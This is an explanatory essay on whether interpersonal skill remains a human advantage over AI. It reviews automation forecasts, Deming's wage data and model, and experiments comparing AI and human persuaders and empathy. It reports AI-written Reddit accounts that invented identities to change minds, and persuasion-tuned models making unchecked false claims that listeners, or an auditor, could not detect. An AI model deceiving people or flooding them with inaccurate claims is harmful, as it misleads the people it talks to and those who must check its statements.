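# Is interpersonal skill a lasting human advantage over AI?

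## What does it mean to call interpersonal skill a lasting human advantage?

Interpersonal skill, or social skill, is the ability to achieve something with or through other people by understanding, persuading, comforting, bargaining or coordinating. Salespeople, nurses, therapists, managers and mediators all depend on it for their living. Many economists and employers expect people to keep doing such work after artificial intelligence (AI) has taken over much other work. A stronger version of this view, the social-skills refuge, is that workers displaced by AI will find lasting employment in jobs built on interpersonal skill.

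The expectation that interpersonal skill will remain a human advantage developed in its current form when computer programs could barely hold a conversation. Much of its credibility comes from two pieces of research, one about the jobs machines could take over and one about the skills employers pay for.

### The social-intelligence barrier

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. They argued that machines could already learn almost any task given enough data, unless an engineering "bottleneck" stood in the way. The three bottlenecks they named were handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence, which negotiation, persuasion and care require. They wrote that computers struggled to recognise human emotion in real time, and struggled even more to respond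 to it sensibly.

Frey and Osborne's evidence for the social barrier came from the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a program and a person and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest, had run such tests since 1990, and no program had convinced the judges. Frey and Osborne attributed this to the large amount of common-sense knowledge that people have but cannot easily spell out for a machine.

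Frey and Osborne then built this barrier into their estimates. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They fitted a statistical classifier to those labels, using nine variables from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation requires, and applied it to 702 occupations. Four of the variables represented social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. The classifier reproduced the hand labels well, but those labels were experts' judgments in 2013 of what machines could do. Nobody measured how well a program persuaded or consoled anyone. Frey and Osborne also limited their forecast that the barriers would hold to "the next decade or two", and the first of those decades ended in 2023.

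In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) wrote that they had earlier concluded socially demanding jobs were safe from automation because chatbots were weak, but that language models had since cast doubt on this. They still expected humans to keep long-standing relationships that benefit from meeting in person. The more transactional a relationship was, they argued, the more readily a machine could take it over. They expected the jobs of telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear.

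The Turing test result that Frey and Osborne relied on in 2013 no longer holds. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants hold five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time and then pick the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, 23% of the time. This does not establish that people lack a lasting advantage in interpersonal skill, since a program can pass for human for five minutes without being able to persuade anyone.

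### What the labour market rewarded

In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, the economist David Deming (2017) sorted US occupations by how much mathematics and social skill they demand, again using O*NET, and tracked their employment and wages from 1980 to 2012. Socially demanding occupations grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of all jobs (a rise from 40% to 45% is 5 percentage points, or pp). Of that growth, 7.2 pp came in jobs that also demand a lot of mathematics and 4.6 pp in jobs that do not. Jobs that demand a lot of mathematics but little social skill, many of them in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 pp. Hourly wages rose by about 26% in jobs demanding both skills, but by only 5.9% in the mathematical, less social ones.

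Deming also studied individuals, using two long-running surveys of young Americans. In the older survey, people one standard deviation above average in social skill (higher than about 84% of their peers, if scores follow a bell curve) earned 10.7% more per hour, or 5.5% more after Deming adjusted for cognitive test scores. Among full-time workers aged 25 to 33, the wage gain from the same difference in social skill rose from 2.0% in the late 1980s and 1990s to 3.7% in 2004–2012, while the return to cognitive skill fell from 20.3% to 15.1%.

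In the MIT lecture slides *Dimensions of skill*, the economist David Autor (2026) still refers students to Deming for why interpersonal skills matter. But Deming had no direct test of social skill, and built a score from how outgoing people said they were as adults and had been at age six, how many school clubs they had joined, and whether they had played school sports. Only the questions about being outgoing were available for the comparison over time. Those answers are a rough proxy for the ability to calm a frightened patient, although Deming points out that a poor proxy would tend to understate the value of the real skill. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, reanalysed the same two surveys and found the growing reward for social skill largely among the college-educated. That is a problem for the idea that interpersonal work can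 take in displaced workers of every kind.

A more basic limit is that the wage data cover 1980 to 2012, when no employer could buy a competent conversational machine. They therefore show what social skill was worth when only people could supply it, but not how people would fare against a rival. For that part of the argument, Deming relied on the judgement that computers were "still very poor at simulating human interaction", because reading and reacting to others is an unconscious process that evolved over thousands of years and that programmers cannot write down as rules. In a 2015 draft of *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, Deming supported this judgement with the "continued failure of the Turing test" and with Frey and Osborne's bottleneck. Deming's work and Frey and Osborne's are therefore not independent evidence of what machines can do, since both relied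 on the poor performance of the same chatbots.

### Deming's model of trading tasks

Deming explained the rising reward with a model of teamwork based on the theory of international trade. Countries gain by specialising in what they are relatively good at making and trading for the rest, and colleagues in the model gain in the same way. Every job consists of many tasks, all of which are needed to make the finished product. A worker's cognitive skill is her average productivity across those tasks, but she is better at some than at others, so two workers with different strengths can both gain by swapping tasks.

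Swapping has a price, because work loses value in meetings, handovers and misunderstandings. Deming gives each worker a social-skill score between 0 and 1. When two workers trade, only a fraction of the work's value survives, equal to the product of their scores:

S* = S₁ × S₂

Deming (2026), in *Management skills are real and measurable*, compares the loss, which social skill reduces, to ice melting in the hold of a ship.

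Suppose Ana and Ben both produce reports, and each report needs one analysis and one write-up. Ana takes 1 day for an analysis and 3 for a write-up. Ben takes 3 days for an analysis and 1 for a write-up. They have 12 working days.

Working alone, Ana and Ben each finish 3 reports, at 4 days per report. If they could trade without any loss, Ana would do 12 analyses and Ben 12 write-ups. They would swap 6 analyses for 6 write-ups, and each would finish 6 reports.

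Now suppose only a fraction S* of the work Ana and Ben trade is usable. Ana makes 12 analyses, keeps x of them and sends the other 12 − x to Ben, who does the same with his write-ups. Ana receives S*(12 − x) usable write-ups. She needs as many write-ups as analyses, so x = S*(12 − x), which gives 12S*/(1 + S*) finished reports for each of them.

| Social skill of Ana and of Ben | Share of value that survives a trade (S*) | Reports each finishes in 12 days |
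|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.0 (each works alone) |

In the last row, Ana and Ben no longer trade. Ana would have to do four analyses, which is four days' work, to get one usable write-up from Ben, and she can write one herself in three days. With these numbers, trading is worthwhile only when S* is above one third. Below that, they gain nothing from trading, even though their talents are very different.

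Two workers can gain from trading tasks even when one is faster at both. If Ana became four times as fast at everything, she would be faster than Ben at both tasks, but a write-up would still take her as long as three analyses, while it would take him a third as long as one analysis. Both could therefore still gain by trading at a suitable rate of exchange. Economists call this comparative advantage. It depends on what each person gives up by doing a task, not on who does it best.

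Several of Deming's predictions follow from the same arithmetic. Social skill is worth more to able workers because they have more to trade. With scores of 0.9, trading adds 2.4 reports each, and if Ana and Ben both worked twice as fast, it would add 4.7. Social skill is also worth more where people's abilities vary a lot from task to task. If both had needed 2 days for either task, they would still have finished 3 reports each alone, and trading could have added nothing. Deming's full version has a continuous range of tasks, and the share that both workers still do themselves is −ln(S*)/θ, where θ (theta) measures how widely their relative productivity varies across tasks. With S* at two thirds, they keep about 41% of tasks to themselves when θ is 1 and about 20% when θ is 2. Deming takes θ to be high in jobs with varied and unpredictable work, such as management, and argues that computers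 have been making most jobs less routine, which in this account is why the reward for social skill has grown.

Deming's model concerns coordination inside a team and contains no communication tasks. Talking is a source of friction in the model, so a worker who spends more hours in meetings for the same output counts as less socially skilled. Clients fit the model only by analogy, as partners who help produce a service tailored to their needs. The model doesn't explain how people persuade a stranger to give to charity or comfort someone after a death. The employment figures cover more, since Deming's O*NET measure of social skill averages coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness. A fundraiser's job can therefore add to the growth in those figures even though the model explains little of what a fundraiser does. Deming's argument does not show that therapists or salespeople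 are safe from AI.

### Three claims inside one assumption

The everyday form of the assumption, that "people skills" will stay human, runs together claims that need different evidence.

The performance claim is that people get better results than AI in interpersonal work. It is false for a given task if AI does as well as skilled people under the same conditions. The comparison has to be with skilled people because AI could outperform hurried amateurs and still do worse than professionals. A tie counts against the claim because people would then have no advantage in results, and AI would probably be cheaper. But a study that finds no difference doesn't establish a tie, since a small trial can easily miss a real difference. A result for one task also may not apply to another, since AI might argue better than a debating champion but be poor at comforting bereaved people.

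The preference claim is that people want a human to do the work even when AI does it as well or better. Evidence about quality cannot refute this claim, since someone may want a priest at their deathbed even if software scores higher on empathy. Evidence against it would be people choosing the AI as often as the human when they know which is which and face the real price and wait for each. Surveys are weaker evidence because respondents can say they prefer a human without having to pay or wait for one. Some people want a human only because they believe humans do the job better, so their preference may disappear if the performance claim is false.

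The remaining claim is that a human lead in performance, or a preference for human service, will last. No single experiment can settle this. If AI already matches skilled people at a task, that rules out a lasting human lead in it. If people are still ahead, the answer depends on how fast the gap is closing from one generation of AI systems to the next and whether anything would stop it from closing. A preference for human service would look less durable if people cared less about having a human as they got used to AI, or if the young cared less than the old. Early forecasters claimed less about durability than people later assumed from their work. Frey and Osborne expected their barrier to last a decade or two, and Deming wrote in 2017 that social interaction had proven hard to automate "at least so far". Deming argued only later that social skill is the human advantage most likely to endure,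 reasoning that people evolved to learn about one another in ways that pattern recognition cannot copy.

The argument that workers can take refuge in social skills holds only if the human advantage is durable and at least one of the other two claims is true. There must also be enough paid work of the right kind for the people who need it, which depends on demand, and tests of skill can't measure that.

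### How experiments test the claims

Experiments on interpersonal skill differ in what they compare and in what they measure, and both affect how much a result is worth.

Researchers often test performance with a blinded comparison, such as Jones and Bergen's Turing test, in which the person judging or being spoken to does not know whether the source is AI or human. Without blinding, people may rate a message lower simply because it came from a machine, which would mix their preferences into the measure of performance. To study preference, researchers instead tell people the source, sometimes attaching different labels to identical text.

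The comparison group also affects what a trial can show. An active control is a group that also has a conversation, but one not meant to change the outcome. If people who discuss immigration with an AI shift their views, while people who chat with it about cooking do not, then the arguments caused the shift, not the novelty of the chat or answering the same question twice. A waiting-list control is a group that receives no treatment until the trial is over. It accounts for the fact that many people get better without treatment, but not for the effects of attention, hope and having something to do about the problem. Beating a waiting list shows that a program is better than waiting, but only a trial that includes counsellors can show whether it is as good as a counsellor.

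Studies of persuasion usually report effects in percentage points, either on a 0–100 attitude scale or in the share of money that people give away. Studies of therapy use questionnaires with different scales, so researchers convert the results into a standardized mean difference (SMD), the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Suppose a treated group averages 10 on a depression questionnaire and an untreated group 13, with a standard deviation of 6. The SMD is 3/6, or 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person is better off than about 69% of the untreated. A larger SMD does not always mean that patients improved more, because it also depends on how much individual scores vary. If the researchers had recruited people who were more alike, with a standard deviation of 3, the same three-point gap would have given an SMD of 1.0.

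The outcomes can be roughly ranked by the strength of the evidence they provide. The weakest are ratings, where people read or receive a reply and score it for empathy or quality. Ratings measure how a message comes across, often to an onlooker with no trouble of their own, and a fluent writer can score well without helping anybody. Attitudes are stronger evidence because something has to change in the recipient. But people report their own attitudes, often minutes after the conversation, when they may be trying to please the researcher or may revert within a week. Behaviour is harder to fake, since giving away money, signing a petition or accepting a worse price takes more than saying you agree, and plenty of people who say they agree never act. Clinical outcomes are the strongest evidence because they measure whether people with a real complaint have fewer symptoms weeks or months later,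 which is the purpose of the work.

Measuring an important outcome does not make up for a weak comparison. Clinical trials often rely on questionnaires that patients fill in themselves, and patients usually know which treatment they had. A trial that finds fewer symptoms among treated patients than among people on a waiting list may be weaker evidence about the performance claim than a blinded study of donations that used a professional fundraiser as the comparison.

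## Can AI out-persuade skilled people?

Persuasion is easier to test than most interpersonal work because a conversation can take just ten minutes, its outcome is easy to measure, and a blinded comparison is simple to arrange. But before 2026, studies rarely compared AI with skilled persuaders, so even a clear win for AI was little evidence of whether it could out-persuade them.

### Early contests with ordinary people

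In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) staged 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each of the 900 participants argued an assigned side against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

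When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent's side were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a human who lacked them. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (odds of 1.812 to 1) when the two were not equally persuasive. Without the details, GPT-4's estimated advantage in odds was 21.9%, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) ran from −16.2% to +77.3%, so GPT-4 could have been slightly worse than these amateurs or a good deal better.

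The original article also reported that GPT-4 did better with personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that result to a calculation error. Chance could plausibly explain the corrected difference (P = 0.07), so the debates do not show that tailoring the argument to the person made GPT-4 more persuasive. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more. Later experiments suggest that such a limit removes much of AI's advantage.

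*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. They chatted with a persuader, either Claude or another participant, who argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, right or wrong. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose that answer. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a person. Claude's lead was wider when the assigned answer was wrong (45.7% against 35.4%) than when it was right (88.6% against 85.1%).

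DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, did less well in a follow-up. Quiz takers went along with it 62.6% of the time, against 59.3% for people on the same types of question, a gap that chance could explain. It had a clear lead only when arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues recruited no new human persuaders for the follow-up, so they compared DeepSeek with the people in their first experiment. Those people were motivated amateurs at best. They stood to earn money, but typed an average of only 14 words per chat, against Claude's 70.

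*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-4 debates and the quiz with Claude. The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people was a negligible 0.02 on a standardized scale, but the results varied far more than chance would explain. Of the 12 comparisons, seven used a single written message, and five of those seven tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. An average across such different set-ups is a poor guide to how well a newer model persuades people in a live conversation.

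*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates. Five onlookers judged who had debated better in each anonymised debate. Llama won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. The onlookers generally scored it above the humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and level with them on most aspects of substance, including evidence and originality.

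### Debaters and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much participants changed their minds, and recruited much stronger human persuaders. Across four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a 0–100 scale, discussed it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. An active control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

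The human persuaders came in five classes:

- Random laypeople were 132 ordinary recruits from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.
- Selected laypeople were 87 winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament. They competed for a tiered pool of prizes.
- Elite debaters were 56 people who had competed at world debating championships. Each had about five practice conversations with real participants, roughly an hour and a half in total.
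- Coached elite debaters were 43 of the same debaters, who came back after training with a tool that the researchers built for them.
- Professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, 19 of them for the experiment on attitudes, and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers paid them £140 an hour, gave them the issues a week ahead and let them compete for the same prizes as the tournament winners.

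The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and earn bonuses of £1,000. They competed against six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to persuade by supplying information.

Across the pooled experiments, AI moved attitudes by 8.2 percentage points more than laypeople did, 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When compared only with AI conversations in the same experiment, elite debaters trailed by 6.0 points. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points relative to the control group, so AI's effect was nearly twice theirs. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with people, depending on the group they talked with.

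To see whether a few exceptional people outperformed AI, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded AI's average of 13.9 percentage points. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points. AI was also more persuasive on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

The blinding was probably imperfect. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, which is a strong clue. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought they were talking to, but in the earlier debates, Salvi and colleagues found that participants recognised GPT-4 about three times in four. Recognising the AI may not have made participants easier to persuade, and if they discounted arguments from machines, it would have made them harder to persuade.

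The fourth experiment measured donations instead of attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues chose Save the Children as the charity to suit the human canvassers. Their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, and 18 of the firm's canvassers took part. After a conversation with one of them or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person, and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, and its donors gave more on average.

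The donations were real but tiny. The firm's past donors had given an average of about £36.50 of their own money, whereas participants in the experiment gave away pennies they had just received. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that the result may not carry over to ordinary donation decisions. That seems right, because a fundraiser's skill may lie largely in overcoming people's reluctance to give a sum that matters to them, and a £1 windfall hardly tests that skill.

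### What remained months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after the original conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI still led by 1.5 pp (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they did with it.

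*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month, which suggests that much of the fading happens quickly. In the 2026 experiments, AI retained 14% of its effect at the later follow-up and people retained 5%. Because some of the effect lasted, it is less likely that participants had simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. AI's higher retention also counts against the idea that people change minds more slowly but more deeply than a machine that bombards its listener with text. But a lead of 1.5 percentage points after most of a year is modest, and a campaign would have to repeat its conversations, or time them just before a decision, to benefit much.

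### Paid listeners and missing professionals

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who they say might do better. The persuaders they did test were also strangers to the people they talked to, so they lacked the trust that a doctor who has treated someone for years, or a friend who texts before an election, starts with.

Participants had also agreed to take part, for about £12 an hour, so the persuaders skipped one of the hardest parts of a canvasser's job, getting a passer-by to stop. The experiments do offer some evidence on holding a willing listener's attention, since participants could end the conversation after their second turn. Conversations with AI lasted 6.5 turns on average, compared with 4.7 for those with coached debaters.

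These gaps help explain a disagreement about how persuasive AI is. Linch accepts that AI beat the experts in the experiments, but places its overall persuasive ability between the median person's and the median professional's, because its visible effects in the world are smaller than one would expect from professional-level skill. Tadepalli (2026) argues similarly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if these systems were superhuman persuaders, there should be signs of it, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use them. Tadepalli finds no such signs.

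Much of this disagreement comes from what each side counts as persuasion. Linch includes capturing attention, building relationships and shaping mass opinion, while the experiments tested what happens once a conversation has begun. AI could argue better than any professional and still have little visible influence, because few people may choose to spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a chatbot. For persuasion, the performance claim is about how well the work goes when someone does it, so a shortage of willing listeners doesn't support it. But the shortage does matter to a fundraiser worried about being replaced, because finding listeners is part of the job.

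Some evidence also comes from people who weren't paid to take part. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts with comments written by GPT-4o. According to Linch, those accounts changed minds at a rate around the 98th percentile of real users. But the accounts invented identities, including that of a rape victim, so the result reflects both skill at argument and deceit that most human users would not have used.

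### Where AI's lead came from

Champion debaters are used to judges and audiences, so they might have lost only because typing to a stranger was unfamiliar. They had also practised without finding out whether they had changed anyone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave 43 of them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have said at important moments. AI still beat them by 4.1 percentage points, down from 6.0 before coaching. But the two figures come from separate experiments, and by the second the debaters had more experience as well as better training, so it is unclear how much the tool itself helped.

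The same experiment included an AI that had to write at a debater's pace. Each reply waited for about as long as a debater would have taken, and the researchers adjusted the length day by day because the models were bad at obeying a word limit. They set each day's target to

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations. Its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60)/0.5, or 42 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

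| Persuader | Average words per message | Average seconds before replying | Gap to unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 pp |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 pp |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

Limiting AI to human length and speed removed its main advantage and its whole lead over the coached debaters, the best-prepared group of people in the study. The difference was 0.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. That interval is narrow enough to call the result a tie, whereas the comparison between plain GPT-4 and amateurs in the earlier debates was inconclusive.

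Some of the difference in speed may have come from the chat interface. It blocked copying and pasting, to keep people from using AI-written text, and did not let human persuaders start typing until their partner had replied. A canvasser at work might have a page of prepared answers. The elite debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute including time to read and think. Most people talk several times faster.

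The restriction to text matters most here. An AI cannot deliver 294 words in a second when it has to speak them; at an ordinary speaking rate, they would take around two minutes. If AI wins by saying more, a phone call or a meeting should shrink its lead, perhaps to something like the tie with the coached debaters. People might also gain from their voice, bearing and reputation, but Hackenburg and colleagues mention two findings that lower expectations. Video has had only a small persuasive advantage over text in political messages, and adding good, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

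AI can conduct such conversations by phone. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 4,300 US adults debated politics with male- and female-sounding AI callers. The sex of the voice made no meaningful difference to how persuasive the caller was. This comparison was between AI voices, so it doesn't show how persuasive a trained human caller would have been.

### Claims per conversation

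Longer, faster messages can include more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims a persuader made in a conversation, a measure they call claim density. Unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The pattern also held among the human groups alone. After adjustment for the number of claims, people were an estimated 0.9 percentage points less persuasive than AI, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

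The link is strong, but the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random. Slowing the AI changed the length, timing and content of its messages together. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, by about 11.8 percentage points on each question. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 or 7 points. Something other than the claims may therefore explain part of the difference in persuasion.

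Liu and colleagues explained Claude's success in the quiz differently. They found that it used more words of total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and that using them was associated with more success. This explanation doesn't fit the later experiments well, because AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders in those experiments and was still far more persuasive.

Stronger evidence that information matters comes from the 2025 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the instructions they gave to AI. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved attitudes by 8.3 percentage points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Two approaches that sound more socially skilled did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive: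 moral reframing, which casts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views and experiences before making a case.

Across the instructions in those experiments, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 pp of persuasion. In 2026, unrestricted AI made 25 more claims than the slowed version, which at that rate implies a gap of 7.5 pp. The actual gap was 4.2 pp. Different models and issues may explain some of the discrepancy, but it is also consistent with diminishing returns, where later claims add less persuasion than earlier ones.

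Adapting to the individual listener made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models people's opinions and the reasons for them, and sometimes demographic and political details, which raised persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points (pp). Training mattered more. The researchers built a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift a listener's opinion, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 pp to 9 pp, roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024. Less well-funded organisations could therefore build strong persuaders too.

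### Whether people could tell which claims were true

In the 2025 experiments, the settings that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its claims were accurate about 12.5 points less often. Under the combination of settings that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

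The evidence suggests that AI does not persuade by lying. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a model that gave the same amount of accurate information might be just as persuasive.

Listeners gave persuaders no reason to be careful about accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as closely associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as closely associated with participants changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between models, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and some much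 less accurate.

The quiz experiment is more encouraging, though only to a limited degree. Claude's success rate began about 13 points above the human persuaders' and fell by about one point with each further question, almost entirely because Claude became less able to persuade people of wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, after they had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. The same experience with a human persuader made no real difference.

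People can evidently catch an AI in a falsehood and hold it against the AI if they already know the answer. In a conversation about tax or immigration policy, most listeners don't, and a stream of 37 claims gives them little chance to look anything up. Prior knowledge offered some protection in the 2026 experiments, though not much: AI's lead over people was 5.4 percentage points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed. The problem extends beyond politics, for instance to an auditor who has to question an AI system about matters the auditor cannot easily check.

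Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. A model that produces false claims faster than anyone could check them fits neither category neatly. It offers reasons and may not aim to deceive anyone, but the listener cannot inspect what it says. A person who argued this way would also be effective, but few people would call that a social skill.

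### Whether this is interpersonal skill

If interpersonal skill means getting results by persuading people, then AI showed more of it than the experts did. A charity that raises money by text message has no reason to care whether donors responded to sympathy or statistics. For that kind of work, the claim that people outperform AI fails. Coached debaters only tied with the slowed AI, which suggests that the claim would fail even if AI had to write like a person.

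Frey and Osborne, and later Deming, expected work that depends on social skills to resist automation because reading another person and reacting sensibly is difficult. That is a narrower skill than persuasion, and little in these experiments suggests that AI won by being better at it than people. Personal information hardly helped AI, techniques built on listening and shared values made it less effective, and its lead disappeared when it had to be brief.

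But people's supposed strength in reading others didn't make them more persuasive in these conversations either. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or attentive questions than on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 percentage points. However, the persuaders were typing to strangers they couldn't see or hear, so the results are weak evidence about how a skilled persuader would do in person.

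AI may also be able to persuade people without being as perceptive as a skilled person. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for the effect of claim density, that a larger number of claims is more likely to include the one a particular listener cares about. A good canvasser tries to work out which argument will matter to the person on the doorstep. An AI that can make 37 claims in a quarter of an hour has less need to work this out, because it can cover most of the possibilities. Nobody has yet tested this explanation against alternatives, such as the possibility that people take a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case.

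AI also did more than recite a list. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Part of the difference could be due to length, since the conversations contained more words than the message. The rest would have to come from responding to what the other person had said, which is at least a modest social ability.

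Participants' impressions in the donation experiment suggest that Claude did not persuade through facts alone. They rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers. It also scored higher on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal, although it had been instructed to explain what a donation achieves. The widest gap was in helping people form a definite plan to give.

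Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such uniformly high scores may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Somebody who has just given away 40 pence may think well of whoever asked for it. The length and speed of the AI's replies may also have raised the scores, since participants in the policy experiments felt less understood when it had to write short, slow ones. The researchers did not test that restriction in the donation experiment, so it is unknown whether Claude would have seemed as warm, or raised as much money, under it.

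## Do people feel better understood by AI than by other people?

In 13 of 15 studies comparing written replies from chatbots and health workers, raters found the chatbots more empathic. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these studies and contrasted them with the 2019 Topol Review, which the UK government commissioned to plan for new technology in the National Health Service. The Topol Review had called empathy and compassion an "essential human skill" that AI could not replicate.

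### Understanding, sharing and caring

Psychologists use the word empathy for several things. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) divides it into three. Understanding, or perspective taking, means working out what another person thinks and feels. Sharing means feeling some of what they feel. Caring, or compassion, means being concerned for the person and wanting to ease their distress. A nurse who notices that a patient dreads an injection has understood him, even if she doesn't share his dread or want to help.

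Wenger and colleagues take the common view that AI has no feelings, so it cannot share a person's feelings or care about them. It can still write sentences that express all three parts of empathy, and ratings of written replies measure that expression. The ratings partly test understanding, because a reply that misreads the situation will usually look wrong, but they cannot show whether the writer shared the feeling or cared. Wording can sway raters a good deal. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, an Australian survey (2026), people judged the empathy of two medical summaries mainly by tone and word choice, and much less by clinical content.

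A flat reply from a person also doesn't prove that the writer felt nothing. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 participants tried to comfort an AI system that described realistic troubles. They reported feeling empathy but regularly failed to express it, and personalised coaching from an AI system made them better at expressing it. But the recipient of a reply has only the words to go on, and expressing sympathy is part of interpersonal skill.

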